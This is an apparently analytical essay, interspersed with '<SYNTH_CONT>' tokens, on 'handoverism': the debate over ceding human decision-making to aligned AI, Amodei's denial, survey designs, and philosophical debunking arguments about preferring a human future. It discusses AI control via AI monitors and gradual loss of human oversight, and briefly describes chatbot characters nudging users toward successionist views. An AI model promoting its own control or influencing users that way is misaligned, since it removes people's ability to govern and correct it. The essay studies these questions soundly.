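Some of the people closest to AI think the kind of future that Blue Rose's respondents disliked might be the best one available. Scott Alexander's October 2026 essay "Against Against Handover", as summarised in *AI: 'Handoverism'* (Parekh, 2026), distinguishes handoverism from successionism, which almost everyone in AI safety opposes. Handoverists still put human interests first, but think that aligned AIs in positions of control may serve those interests best, a view Alexander finds plausible.

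Alexander describes five versions, including "President Claude", "Night Watchman" and "God". In "God", he imagines a godlike AI that has passed every alignment check we wanted to make. He would let it choose "its own direction for itself and for humanity", according to a passage quoted in *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026). Teslo thinks he prefers this version, though she isn't certain she has understood him.

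Bentham's Bulldog (2026), a pseudonymous author, takes a firmer position in the Forethought essay *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, and thinks it very important to hand most high-stakes decisions to AIs that reflect on morality, provided they are aligned, coherent and well tested first. Neither writer proposes giving power to today's AIs.

Teslo objects that she can't see what democracy would mean after a handover, or when most of humanity would have consented to one. She also doubts that anyone could establish that an AI was benevolent, and finds no satisfying account of how people would remain useful to one another. Her disagreement with Alexander turns on whether governing ourselves is one of our interests or only a means to them. If people want to run their own affairs even when someone else would run them better, an AI can't satisfy all their interests while it rules them.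 Alexander could answer that an aligned AI would know this and might leave people to govern themselves. But they would then govern themselves only as long as the AI allowed it.

Zvi Mowshowitz also dislikes handover, but says in *Being Against Handoverism* (2026) that every alternative anyone has suggested is either worse or "severely unstable", except not building superintelligent AI at all. Competition, for example, might make human control unstable. If one company waits for people to approve each of its AI's decisions and a competitor does not, the competitor will move faster and may take the first company's customers. The first company could keep humans in charge only by accepting the loss or persuading everyone else to wait as well.

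Mowshowitz discusses a proposal from Boaz Barak, a researcher who wants to keep humans in control by using AI to monitor other AI and by keeping aligned systems ahead of misaligned ones. He praises the proposal but notes that it needs a limit on the pace of progress, which Barak doesn't know how to set or enforce. Mowshowitz calls the companies' position "The Plan is No Plan", which is a strong objection to anyone who promises both superintelligence and human control. The objection doesn't make handover more attractive, and Mowshowitz's own alternative is closer than the companies' to what many Americans told Blue Rose they wanted.

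### What Amodei said and what others say he thinks

The argument reached Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 25 November 2026. Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that many people inside Anthropic thought humanity should surrender some decision-making power to superintelligent AI. The claim came from unnamed sources, and some of the criticism came from Anthropic's competitors. Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI, told Mills that it was extraordinarily common in AI safety circles to expect a handover. He added, "People don't always think it's good. Some people do."

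Amodei denied the same day that he held this view. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, quotes him calling it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. Amodei wrote that society should not give up legitimacy or self-determination for "efficiency or security". He said the Axios report had blurred the difference between an AI that governs society and one that completes a whole task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug.

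Amodei's earlier remarks mostly fit that distinction. Mills quotes him saying in February that "we really want to turn it over" to AI when lives or safety are at stake, but also that there would be "many cases where we do want to stay in charge", even if humans made worse decisions. An essay he wrote in 2024 fits less easily. One possibility it suggests is an economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in humans. Distributing resources that way would be much closer to governing than driving a car is.

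Critics disagree about whether to believe the denial. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks it is reasonable to infer support for handover from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. Mowshowitz says the denial matches everything he knows Amodei has said in public, and calls the Axios framing uncharitable. Mills also cites an old Anthropic slide describing the company's vision as a "utopia ruled by god in a box". Mowshowitz dates the slide to 2023 and doubts it received full corporate approval.

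An AI is governing, rather than completing a task, when people can no longer refuse the result. If an AI writes a national budget and parliament can send it back, the AI has completed a task. If no member of parliament can understand the budget, the vote is a formality, and power has passed to the AI without anyone deciding to hand it over. Castro quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who fears that within 20 years nobody will understand finance or politics. Someone who sincerely opposes handing power to AI could still help to hand it over in this way.

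### Group identity

The public may resist these futures because people see humanity as a group and AI as a threat to it. Fabio Sani and colleagues (2007) studied perceived collective continuity, the belief that a group persists through time, with traditions it passes on and a connected history. People who saw more continuity in their nation tended to identify with it more strongly. In later experiments by Sani, Herrera and Bowe (2009), reminding people of their own death made them see their group as more continuous. Belonging to the group apparently let them be part of something that would outlast them.

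If people think of humanity in this way, replacement would threaten what they expect to survive them, even if it harmed nobody now alive. Wohl, Branscombe and Reysen (2010) found that people who feared for their group's future felt "collective angst" and became more eager to strengthen the group. But these studies concerned groups such as nations, which have rivals and have lost to them before. Nobody knows whether people feel the same about humanity, which has never had a rival.

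Some evidence suggests that machines make people more aware of being human. Jackson, Castelo and Gray (2020) reminded some participants that robots were taking over more work. These participants became more willing to accept people of other races and religions as leaders and family members, apparently because all humans now seemed more alike. Maryland's governor, Wes Moore, appealed to a shared human identity when he told Axios that God gave humanity dominion over the Earth, "not to robots, not to agents".

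Psychologists who study prejudice distinguish realistic threats, to a group's safety, jobs and power, from symbolic threats to its values and identity. Złotowski, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck (2017) showed people videos of robots and told some of them that the robots could ignore human commands. Those viewers saw more of both kinds of threat and were more opposed to robotics research. A machine that can ignore a command to stop is more dangerous than one that can't, so a person could fear it for the same reason they fear a car with faulty brakes, without being hostile to it as an out-group.

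### Self-government, income and safety

People may also resist AI without having any feelings about AI as a group. A bus driver who objects to self-driving buses because she expects to lose her job would object just as much to being replaced by cheaper drivers from another town. Teslo favours an explanation of this kind. She thinks people sense that they would lose the leverage they now have through their work and their place in institutions, even if they have no name for it.

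The Blue Rose results give this explanation some support. About as many people opposed a world without work as viewed an AI-run future negatively, even though simple machines could abolish work under a wholly human government. 59 per cent rejected living under superintelligent AI, but only 45 per cent wanted no superintelligent agents to exist. So at least 14 per cent of respondents rejected AI rule without asking for a world without such AIs, as we'd expect of people who mainly mind being ruled.

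Party differences in the polls that Hendrix collected also suggest that concern about AI involves more than loyalty to the species. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to want a slower pace or think AI was moving too fast, by 10 points in a Fox News poll and 27 in the CBS one. Both groups are human, but they differ in how much they trust companies and regulation, and in whether they support a president who opposes a slowdown. However, those questions were about pace, and people who disagree about regulation in the near term might still agree about whether humans should exist in the distant future.

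Castro cites a Reuters/Ipsos survey in which 77 per cent of Americans worried that data centres would raise electricity prices. Someone with that worry might answer every question about AI a little more negatively, including questions about the distant future.

Both explanations could be true of the same person. A nationalist and a democrat may both resist a foreign occupation, and most people who resist one are a bit of each. To tell the two motives apart, it would help to ask whether they would accept an equally unaccountable ruler from their own country.

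### How to tell the explanations apart

A survey could ask the same thing about AI. The researchers would describe a future in which everyone is healthy, and vary at random who makes the major decisions and whether voters can remove them. Each participant would read one version and rate it from 0 to 100. These scores are invented, to show how the researchers would read the results:

| Who decides | Voters can remove them | Nobody can remove them |
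|---|---|---|
| A council of human experts | 75 | 30 |
| A council of AIs | 60 | 15 |

In this example, losing the vote lowers the score by 45 points whether humans or AIs are in charge, while replacing humans with AIs lowers it by 15. This would suggest that most of the resistance is about self-government. If people cared only about group identity, the scores would differ between the rows but not between the columns.

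The remaining 15 points could still have several causes. People might think the AIs are less competent or doubt that anyone could vote them out. The survey should vary the councils' past performance and check what participants believed, as Caviola and colleagues did when they described chimpanzees with human-level minds. It should also promise a secure income in some versions and not in others. If this promise made AI rule much more acceptable, especially to people whose jobs were at risk, many participants had been worried about money.

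The researchers could measure identity by asking participants several weeks beforehand how strongly they identify with humanity and how much its continuity matters to them. If identity drives the resistance, people with high scores should object more to AI rule, even when voters can remove the AIs and everyone has an income. They might also object to an equally competent council of aliens.

Surveys should ask about peaceful replacement separately, because a person who insists on voting may not mind who lives on Earth once all the voters have died. One group could read that people gradually stopped having children and left nobody behind. Another could read that artificial minds with good lives took their place, and a third that other humans did. The difference between the last two groups' answers would come closer to measuring *h*, the weight on human continuity, than anything in the Blue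 Rose poll, provided participants believed that the artificial minds were sentient.

### What might sway the builders

The people building AI also have identities and interests. No one has asked them the Blue Rose questions, so we don't know exactly how far they differ from the public. Teslo estimates that 30 to 40 per cent of the AI safety community outside the companies supports some version of handover, and that the share is higher among people in core roles inside the companies. But she bases this on conversations during her first few weeks in San Francisco, and her figure may include people who only expect a handover. One developer told her that permanent rule by AI was "not my preferred outcome", but much better than everyone dying.

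Builders' careers and investments could affect what they believe as well as what they say. A researcher who has spent ten years on AI and whose savings are in an AI company's shares has reasons to hope that a future shaped by AI will be good. An OpenAI employee who posts under the name roon wrote that betting on the future of machines had been "the single most important predictor of success" for organisations in recent decades. Mowshowitz quotes roon as adding that organisations end up hastening that future whatever their original goal.

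But financial interest doesn't clearly favour handover or successionism. A company can sell just as many subscriptions by calling AI a tool, and in 2026 that is the more popular message. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". Amodei accused unnamed rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning" for using such language while building much the same products as others. According to Mills, some AI leaders privately worry that talk of turning decisions over to AI feeds a public backlash. Builders therefore have a motive to keep quiet about any support for handover and to exaggerate any opposition to it.

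Shared identity may influence AI builders more than money does. Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, argues that AI thinkers in the San Francisco Bay Area have moved from a "large-coalition" outlook to a "small-coalition" one. He criticises a plan, defended by Alexander, for safety-minded companies to build very powerful AI before more reckless ones do and use their lead to make it safe. Buterin thinks this amounts to saying that we are the good guys and so should get there first, an argument that openly domineering nationalists also make. If he is right, the builders favour their own group, and may not favour machines over humans at all.

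Supporters of the plan can reply that some companies are more careful than others, and that preferring the careful ones isn't a bias. The researchers could examine this with something like the swap test, asking employees of an AI company whether they would accept a handover to a competitor's or another country's AI if it had passed the same tests. Someone who would trust only their own company's AI needs to explain what the tests missed.

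In *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025), AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit offers a more specific explanation of why successionism spreads, starting from the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs. A developer may think that she is a good person doing exciting work, but also that this work could end human control of the world or kill everyone. A story that removes the conflict will appeal to her whether or not it is true. Successionism removes it by casting her as a hero on the right side of history, with a good future ahead. It can also build on familiar ideas, such as the widening of the moral circle to include new groups.

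Kulveit adds that AIs may help spread these ideas. A chatbot character that claims to be conscious, or appeals to people's protective instincts, will keep some users talking and may lead them to post its messages elsewhere. These characters tend to talk about partnership between humans and AI more than replacement, but they could still make people more sympathetic to a successor.

Some indirect evidence supports the idea that builders look for ways to deal with responsibility. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) draws on 57 interviews with AI professionals, along with millions of newspaper articles and social media posts. It found that the difficulty of deciding who was responsible for AI's effects on society influenced how people framed the technology, for example as a passive tool or a humanlike mind. Framings other than successionism could also bring relief,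 since a developer who thinks of AI as just a tool can tell herself that its users are responsible for whatever happens.

Not every builder finds such relief. In an interview that Teslo describes, Tao Lin, a researcher on Anthropic's safeguards team, said that nearly everyone would become permanently unemployable and that people should be angry with him and everyone else developing AI. When asked about that anger, he said, "We live in a bubble. I won't meet those people." He doesn't claim to be a hero or promise that everyone will like the result, but his remark suggests that distance from the people affected can also make the conflict easier to live with.

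There is also a simpler explanation than Kulveit's, which is that some people find the arguments for successionism convincing. Kulveit doubts this accounts for much of its spread, because questions about value and the far future are so hard that people can find profound-sounding reasons for almost any position. That is true, but it applies equally to the arguments for keeping humans in charge. One could also explain warnings of extinction in a similar way, since the people who give them may enjoy feeling that they know a terrible secret. Shiller's case for replacement doesn't depend on anyone feeling guilty about building AI.

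These explanations lead to different predictions. If successionism mainly relieves discomfort, it should be most common among people who think AI is dangerous but keep building it, and it should fade after they leave the industry. If people are successionists mainly because arguments persuaded them, their views should depend more on what they think about consciousness and welfare than on where they work. Researchers would need to question people before they join AI companies, because those who already hope for digital successors might be more likely to apply.

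## Does a tribal origin discredit the preference?

Jan Kulveit traced the appeal of successionism to the discomfort of building something dangerous. The wish for a human future can also be explained unflatteringly, as something we inherited from ancestors who survived by siding with their own tribe. Robin Hanson's charge of partiality is partly an explanation of this kind. But many true beliefs have embarrassing causes, so a critic has to show why this cause makes the belief untrustworthy.

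In *Speciesism and Tribalism*, Jaquet tries to discredit the belief that humans matter more than animals by tracing it to our tribal psychology. He imagines that Pam comes home after a night out and sees a kangaroo at her kitchen table. Then she remembers eating mushrooms that cause hallucinations of marsupials. There may still be a kangaroo, but seeing one no longer gives her a reason to think so. If she also had a perfectly reliable burglar alarm that had stayed silent, she would have a reason to think the kitchen was empty. Jaquet compares our tribal psychology to the mushrooms, not to the alarm. He wants to remove a reason for believing that humans matter more, not to prove that they don't.

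### Tribes, races and species

Jaquet uses "tribalism" for an evolved tendency towards in-group favouritism. His argument has five premises:

1. The main evidence that humans matter more than other animals is a strong and widespread intuition.
2. Tribalism largely shapes this intuition.
3. Tribalism evolved because it helped our ancestors pass on their genes, whether or not the moral beliefs it gave them were true.
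4. Tribalism has also produced many false moral beliefs, such as racist ones.
5. Either of these facts is evidence that tribalism is an unreliable source of moral beliefs.

Therefore, the intuition gives us little or no reason to believe that humans matter more.

For at least 50,000 years, humans lived in tribes of a few thousand people, too many for everyone to know everyone else. Jaquet thinks this favoured people who could quickly tell insiders from outsiders and trust the insiders. We now apply the same psychology to nations, religions and races, and he thinks we also apply it to our species. In one experiment he cites, British participants paired French names with animal words such as "wild" more often than they did English names. He also points out that people feel more empathy for abused animals that are closely related to us. That is weaker evidence, because someone who cared only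 about suffering might also feel more empathy for a chimpanzee than for a lizard, if they were surer that the chimpanzee suffers.

*Are the folk utilitarian about animals?* (Kahane and Caviola, 2022) describes a study that comes closer to isolating the effect of species. Some participants judged whether it was permissible to kill 10 puppies to save 100. Others judged the same choice about patients who had permanently lost the ability to feel anything. People thought it more wrong to sacrifice the patients, even though they believed the puppies could suffer more. So being human seems to matter to people apart from any capacity to suffer. Tribalism could be the cause, but a Catholic who learned as a child that every human being has dignity would protect the patients too.

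In another study that Kahane and Caviola report, speciesist attitudes correlated with racist ones at 0.32. This fits Jaquet's view that the two have a common root, but it accounts for only about a tenth of the variation between people. His view also has trouble explaining why children aged 6 to 10 put humans before animals much less than adults do, since he cites evidence that three-year-olds already prefer faces of their own race. He could answer that children have to learn which groups matter, but then the preference would depend more on upbringing, and less on evolution, than his third premise suggests.

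Kahane and Caviola call the claim that bias drives the priority of humans "both premature and too strong". They conclude only that without these biases we would see a considerably smaller moral gap between humans and animals, though perhaps still a gap.

The fourth premise also requires us to count the true moral beliefs that tribalism has produced. Jaquet doubts that there are many. Someone who thinks that citizens owe each other more than they owe foreigners, or that soldiers should not desert their comrades, will count more. How bad tribalism's record looks therefore depends partly on which loyalties one already accepts.

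### The meat-eater's excuse

Jaquet's *A Debunking Argument Against Speciesism* had earlier attributed speciesism to a different cause, cognitive dissonance, which is the discomfort people feel when their behaviour conflicts with their beliefs. Most meat-eaters think it is wrong to harm animals unnecessarily, yet they eat meat they don't need. They can escape the discomfort by giving up meat or by deciding that animals don't matter much.

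Jaquet and Florian Cova tested this in three online studies. In one, some meat-eaters read an ethical argument for vegetarianism and others read about its health benefits. On a scale from 1 to 6, everyone then rated their agreement with statements such as "We should always elevate human interests over the interests of animals." Across the studies, meat-eaters who had been thinking about harm to animals tended to score between 3.8 and 4.2, and the others between 3.6 and 3.8. The 81 vegetarians scored far lower.

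Jaquet infers that dissonance is the main cause of the belief, and that the ethical argument only increased a discomfort that meat-eaters feel all the time. He also cites an experiment in which people who learned how intelligent tapirs are gave them a higher moral standing, but people who learned the same about pigs did not. The participants generally believed that intelligence mattered, but seem to have ignored it when it gave them a reason not to eat pork.

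Hill and Bertrand (2020), in *Why Do We Believe Humans Matter More than Other Animals?*, reply that dissonance may only strengthen a belief that people already hold. They imagine a similar study in the United States before the Civil War. Slave owners who read moral arguments against slavery agree more strongly with racist statements than other slave owners do, and people without slaves mostly disagree. We would not conclude that owning slaves was the main cause of racism, because many people without slaves were racist too. Hill and Bertrand think the same goes for vegetarians, who can disagree that human interests should *always* come first and still think that they sometimes should. Most people also think dogs matter less than humans, even in countries where nobody eats dogs.

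The reply seems right about these studies. Among the roughly 1,500 meat-eaters, how often someone ate meat correlated at only 0.17 with speciesist belief, accounting for about 3 per cent of the variation. Jaquet can say that eating any meat is enough to cause dissonance, so frequency is a poor measure of it. He can also fall back on the claim that even partial influence from an irrelevant cause weakens a belief. Hill and Bertrand answer that nearly all beliefs are partly influenced by such causes. If another process would produce the belief without dissonance, the critic has to show that this process is also unreliable.

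Tribalism could be that other process, and Jaquet combines the two arguments by subtraction. Suppose someone is 90 per cent confident that humans matter more, and that dissonance contributes 25 points of this confidence and tribalism 30. At most 35 per cent would then be justified. These numbers are only illustrative, and the subtraction works only if the two contributions don't overlap. If people see animals as outsiders partly because they eat them, some of the 55 points are counted twice. Even 35 per cent is a lot of confidence to ignore in a decision as large as ending the human line.

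### From animals to successors

Jaquet's arguments do not easily apply to artificial minds. People don't eat AIs, so the meat paradox can't explain why they rank humans above AIs. An economy that ran on digital labour might create a similar conflict, but most people formed their views before such an economy existed.

Tribalism is a more likely influence, though it is hard to predict whether it would lead people to treat AIs as insiders or outsiders. Jaquet observes that we can tell humans from other creatures at a glance and never meet anything whose humanity is in doubt. That no longer holds when a voice on the telephone could belong to a person or a machine. People also use language to identify insiders, and an AI may speak our language better than our neighbours do.

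The preference for a human future also differs in content from the belief Jaquet targets, which is that human interests count for more than the equal interests of animals. Someone who would flip a coin between saving a human and saving an alien may still want humanity to continue, perhaps because she hopes for grandchildren. She doesn't discount anyone's pain, so a critic would need separate evidence that her wish comes from tribalism.

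In the debate about animals, Jaquet contrasts the intuition that humans matter more with the intuition that merely biological differences don't matter. If the first is untrustworthy, it can't count against the second, and he concludes that speciesism is wrong. The same argument gives successionists less support. Discrediting the preference for humans at most reduces *h*, the extra weight on human continuity, to zero. In the opening choice between equally good futures, that leaves no reason to prefer either one. Anyone who wants to replace humanity still has to show that the successors' lives would be better, and that this is a reason to create them.

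The arguments also have very different effects on the three reasons for wanting a human future. They threaten the belief that humans are worth more in themselves, because that belief usually rests on intuition. They barely weaken the safekeeping reason, which rests on predictions about machines, except where dislike of machines has distorted those predictions. It is harder to say whether they threaten loyalty.

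### Parents and their children

Parental love almost certainly evolved, because babies whose parents neglected them tended not to survive. Few people think this origin discredits parental love. Love is not a belief, so it can't be false, but parents also believe that they ought to save their own child before a stranger's. If evolution discredits the beliefs it shaped, it should discredit this one too.

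Jaquet answers first that love of family and tribalism come from separate mechanisms. Love of family evolved because relatives share genes, whereas tribalism helps large groups of strangers cooperate, so the bad record of tribalism doesn't count against love of family. His second answer is that we shouldn't take duties to family for granted, since evolution may have left our belief in them unjustified too.

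The first answer is good, but it defends parents only against the charge about racism and other false beliefs. Both mechanisms evolved, so if an evolutionary origin is enough to discredit a belief, it discredits parents' beliefs as well as nationalists'. Jaquet's second answer accepts this. But many readers will be surer that a mother may save her own child than of any theory about evolution and moral truth, and will give up the theory.

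Philosophers call this kind of reply Moorean, after G. E. Moore, who was surer that he had hands than of any argument to the contrary. Jaquet (2023), in *Against Moorean Defences of Speciesism*, accepts such replies unless they start from a belief that has a debunking explanation. That restriction doesn't help him against the mother, because her belief has a debunking explanation only if an evolutionary origin is discrediting, which she denies.

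So the third premise has implications that most people would reject, and the case against loyalty to humans has to rest mainly on tribalism's record. But the comparison with parents helps loyalists less than they might hope. Family feeling may explain why someone wants her own grandchildren to inherit the Earth, but someone who cares about unknown humans in the year 3000 is attached to a large group of strangers, as tribalists are.

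### Whether loyalty makes a claim

Loyalists such as Bernard Williams don't claim that humans are worth more than other beings. If the debunking argument is about that claim, they can accept all of it.

Loyalists usually think, however, that people are at least permitted to favour humanity, or have a reason to, and they expect other humans to understand. This belief also rests largely on intuition, and "we should look after our own" is the sort of belief that tribalism would produce. A critic can therefore use the same argument against the permission instead of the ranking.

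Jaquet also objects to loyalty on grounds that don't depend on its origin. He suggests that we have special duties to relatives because treating them as strangers would damage or destroy our relationship with them. Treating people without regard to race destroys no relationship, and neither would giving an animal's suffering the same weight as a human's. This argument is persuasive about suffering but less so about succession, because generations hand on languages, debts and unfinished work, and expect others to take them up. If the last generation dies childless, that relationship ends. John Danaher thinks artificial heirs could continue it, so a loyalist would still have to explain why they couldn't.

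A more modest loyalist might say only "I want there to be humans", as one might want there to be tigers. This is a wish, not a claim, so it can't be debunked as false. It also has less authority. Other people have some reason to take it into account, as they would any strong wish, but it doesn't show that they are wrong if they feel differently.

### The origins of impartiality

Impartial beliefs have causes too. Jaquet quotes Guy Kahane's demand that anyone who debunks an opponent's belief should first rule out a similar influence on their own. If every moral belief comes from a moral sense that evolved and often errs, pointing to a belief's origin gives neither side an advantage.

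In 2012 Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer argued that impartiality is an exception. Natural selection should favour people who help themselves, their relatives and those who return favours, so it is hard to see how it could have spread equal concern for distant strangers. They think we reach the principle by reasoning. Jaquet explains how this might happen with an analogy from Michael Huemer. Our eyes evolved for seeing things on Earth, but they can also see stars, which was no use to our ancestors. Intelligence that evolved for practical problems may likewise let us grasp moral truths that did not help us survive.

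This may be the best available account of how impartiality could have a less discrediting origin than tribalism, but it leaves two gaps. First, a belief that did not spread through genes can still have a cause unrelated to its truth. People might profess concern for everyone because it makes them look trustworthy, or because they grew up in a religion that preached it. Second, impartial concern needs some view of what is good for people. The belief that pain is bad is an obvious product of evolution, and without it impartial people would have little basis for judging what is good or bad for others.

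Singer could say that we know pain is bad by feeling it, not by trusting an intuition. That is plausible, and it would save much of utilitarian ethics. But successionists also need to get from "this being's pain matters" to "we have a reason to create happy beings in place of ourselves", and we hardly learn that step from experience.

### If values depend on us

Jaquet's third premise assumes that there are moral truths our beliefs could fail to match. Moral realists think there are, and that these truths don't depend on anyone's attitudes. Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, asks realists how these truths are related to the evolutionary forces that shaped our values. If there is no relation, we would be right only by luck. If realists say that evolution favoured ancestors who could perceive moral truths, they need evidence for this. Street thinks a better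 explanation of our values is that ancestors who valued their children's survival left more descendants.

Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, takes a single normative claim and argues that, whether or not it is true, realists can answer Street's dilemma. But Street concludes that we should give up realism rather than our values. Antirealists hold that what is valuable depends in some way on what we value, so the nonrational causes of our values needn't have led us away from the truth about what is valuable.

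If that is right, loyalty to humans is not defective for failing to track independent truths, so the third premise does not undermine it. The fourth premise needs rewording, because "false" can no longer mean "contrary to a truth independent of our attitudes". An antirealist can still observe that tribalism often gives people attitudes they reject on reflection. Someone who has given up a prejudice against foreigners has reason, by her own standards, to examine her feelings about machines closely. The dissonance argument also still holds, since a person who decides that robots feel nothing because that belief is convenient has made a mistake about robots, whatever the status of morality.

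If antirealism is true, then, the loyalist has to return to the reflection test and take the facts about tribalism into account. Some people would keep the preference and some would not, and on many antirealist views neither group need be mistaken. Singer would find this unacceptable, because he thinks reason reveals objective truths, including that one individual's good matters no more than another's from the point of view of the universe. Williams denied that there is such a point of view. Findings about tribalism will not settle this dispute, which is much older than the one about AI.

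### Reversing the offer

Besides tribalism, status quo bias could lie behind a preference for humans. We might want humanity to continue just because humans are here now. Bostrom and Ord designed the reversal test to expose this bias in judgments about changes along a scale, such as the length of life. The test relies on the fact that few points on a long scale can be better than all the points near them.

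Human continuity has no such scale. The share of people who are human is already 100 per cent and can't go up. Bostrom and Ord also say that the test is less definite about very large changes and deals only with consequences, not rights. Clarke (2016) argues in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement* that the test is useful in even fewer cases.

We can adapt the idea by swapping the roles of humans and machines. Suppose someone proposes that a long-established machine civilisation should gradually give way to humans, whose lives would go equally well. Someone who objects to replacing humans with machines but welcomes this proposal favours humans, while someone who objects to both favours whichever group is already established.

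The latter attitude might not be a bias. Nebel (2015), in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, argues that Cohen's case for preserving valuable things can make it rational to prefer the status quo. His example is Job, who lost his children and later had ten more. Nobody thinks the new children made up for the old ones. Nebel also warns against judging a practice today only by how it began. Even if Britain had chosen to drive on the left out of superstition, that would not determine which side its drivers should use now.

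Bostrom and Ord's second device, the double reversal test, works better here. In their example, a poison in the water lowers everyone's intelligence and a therapy restores it. When the poison later fades, the therapy's effect remains, so people would become cleverer than they were originally. It would be absurd to poison the water again to prevent this, so the therapy would probably have been good even without the poison.

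Suppose, similarly, that a virus halves the number of births, and people create four billion artificial minds to keep the world's population at eight billion. A century later the virus disappears. Should people stop making artificial minds and let their number dwindle until the world is wholly human again? Someone who thinks they need not has some reason to welcome a mixed world even without a virus. But unlike raised intelligence, the artificial minds would by then be friends and colleagues with claims of their own. A person can also accept a mixed world without accepting a world without humans.

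### Changing the successor

Another adaptation is to keep the future the same and change who lives in it. Suppose that in every version the people alive today die naturally, and ten billion individuals live on Earth a thousand years later. They have the same welfare and capacities in each version, read our books and keep our festivals. They could be:

- distant human descendants;
- uploads, who began as copies of human minds and run on computers;
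- aliens of flesh and blood, who settled peacefully and took up human culture;
- AIs that engineers built from scratch.

Uploads and AIs run on computers, while aliens and AIs have no human ancestors. Which of these successors a person approves of less therefore gives some idea of what they care about.

| Where approval drops | Human descendants | Uploads | Aliens | AIs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | High | High | High | High |
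| Minds on computers | High | Low | High | Low |
| Minds without human ancestors | High | High | Low | Low |
| Everyone but biological humans | High | Low | Low | Low |
| AIs alone | High | High | High | Low |

Eliezer Yudkowsky should show no drop, since he wants values rather than a species to continue. That wouldn't mean he approved of the AIs companies are building, because nobody can promise that those will have good lives or keep our festivals. It also wouldn't rule out loyalty to a culture, since all four successors share one. To detect that loyalty, we would have to repeat the test with successors whose culture was strange to us.

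A drop for minds on computers could come from substratism, a bias against minds because of what they run on, or from doubt that uploads feel anything. If the drop disappeared among participants who believed that uploads can feel, doubt was the cause.

Tribalism, ordinary family feeling and Nina Panickssery's concern for descent should all produce a drop for aliens and AIs, so we can't infer from this pattern whether the preference has a discreditable origin. Given the rescue dilemmas in *Humans first*, a drop for aliens would not be surprising.

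If only biological humans get high approval, the preference seems to depend on species or body. This pattern is the most vulnerable to Jaquet's argument that merely biological differences don't matter. But a believer in human dignity might give the same answers because of a doctrine about the soul.

A drop for AIs alone would be the hardest result to explain as bare speciesism or substratism, because aliens aren't human and uploads aren't flesh, yet neither would have caused a drop. Someone who responded this way might want a successor to have either human ancestors or a living body. Or they might distrust AI companies and be unable to set that aside when they read about the year 3000.

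None of these patterns would show that a preference is mistaken. A drop shows which feature needs a defence, and such a defence may exist.

### What should change minds

Jaquet notes that tribalism is strongest when a division between groups is salient, and that debates about speciesism constantly remind people that "we" are humans and "they" are not. Researchers could vary this salience by describing the same peaceful succession to some participants as machines replacing us, and to others as a civilisation whose members slowly change from humans to machines. If approval hardly differed, Jaquet's followers should conclude that tribalism explains less of the preference than they thought. They should also reconsider their view if people who show little favouritism towards their nation or race wanted a human future as much as everyone else.

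If a few words about "us" and "them" greatly changed approval, loyalists should trust the strength of their feelings less. They should also worry if they would resist a change to human rule as firmly as a change to machine rule, because they would be loyal to incumbents rather than to humanity. Those who believe that humans have superior worth need to identify a morally relevant difference between humans and equally capable machines. If they can't, they are relying on the intuition that Jaquet attacks.

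Experiments on impartialists are a greater threat to their position than experiments on tribalism. If people endorsed equal concern for machines mainly when others were watching, or when it suited their employer, impartial convictions would have to be discounted as much as tribal ones. The same would apply to the convictions of someone who dismisses loyalty to humanity because it evolved, but would save their own children before anyone else's.

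## What a human-first preference should count for in an AI's values

People may argue for decades about whether the wish for a human future is a bias, but developers of powerful AI have to decide much sooner how much that wish should count. This decision is part of value specification, which means choosing which values, and whose, an AI system should act on. Telling the AI to follow "human values" doesn't avoid this decision. The advocacy group Animal Ethics argues in *Why current language models should align* that somebody still has to choose those values and turn them into rules.

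### Where the preference enters

Suppose a company wants its AI to advise governments about the distant future, and surveys the public to find out what the AI should aim for. The company surveys only humans, so it has favoured them before anyone answers. Some respondents write that humans should always be in charge. If the company combines the answers by majority vote, the mild preference of 60 people will outweigh the desperate wish of 40. It might also act on what respondents would have said with more time and better information, which could strengthen their preference for humans or remove it.

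Fixing one of these steps doesn't fix the others. The company could delete every answer that favours humans and still build an AI that neglects digital minds, because no digital mind took the survey. In *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, Adrià Moret argues that designers can't leave the AI to work out whose views to include or how to combine them. An AI that tried would already need a rule for whose opinions to consult.

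### What people would want if they knew more

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that a superintelligence should do what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish they were, and had matured further together. He begins with the example of Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, when the diamond is in box B. A helper who knew this would not just hand Fred box A, because Fred wants the diamond.

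The same reasoning can change moral decisions. Fred decides to kill Steve and tells himself that Steve is a danger to others, but his real motive is hatred. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he would be horrified by his plan if his hatred faded. An AI acting on Fred's extrapolated volition would not kill Steve.

The AI would model how people's wishes would change and act only where the results agreed. It would weigh how strong and clear a wish was as well as how many people held it, so a strong, clear wish held by 10 per cent of humanity might cancel a weak, confused one held by 60 per cent. Yudkowsky also suggested that the AI should need less agreement to prevent something than to steer humanity into a particular future, though he wasn't sure this rule belonged in the starting design. Under such a rule, a fairly small group of determined opponents could block even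 a peaceful replacement of humanity.

It is hard to predict whether loyalty to humans would survive the process. Yudkowsky expects many group hatreds to cancel out. Catholics and Protestants in Belfast want opposite things for each other, while Gandhi and Martin Luther King wished everyone well, so their wishes reinforce each other. But hatreds cancel only if the process counts both sides, and Yudkowsky would include only the humans alive at the time. Belfast Protestants would be there to offset the loyalties of Belfast Catholics, but no machines would be there to offset loyalty to humans. The process could therefore dissolve nationalism and keep loyalty to the species, even if the two were equally justified.

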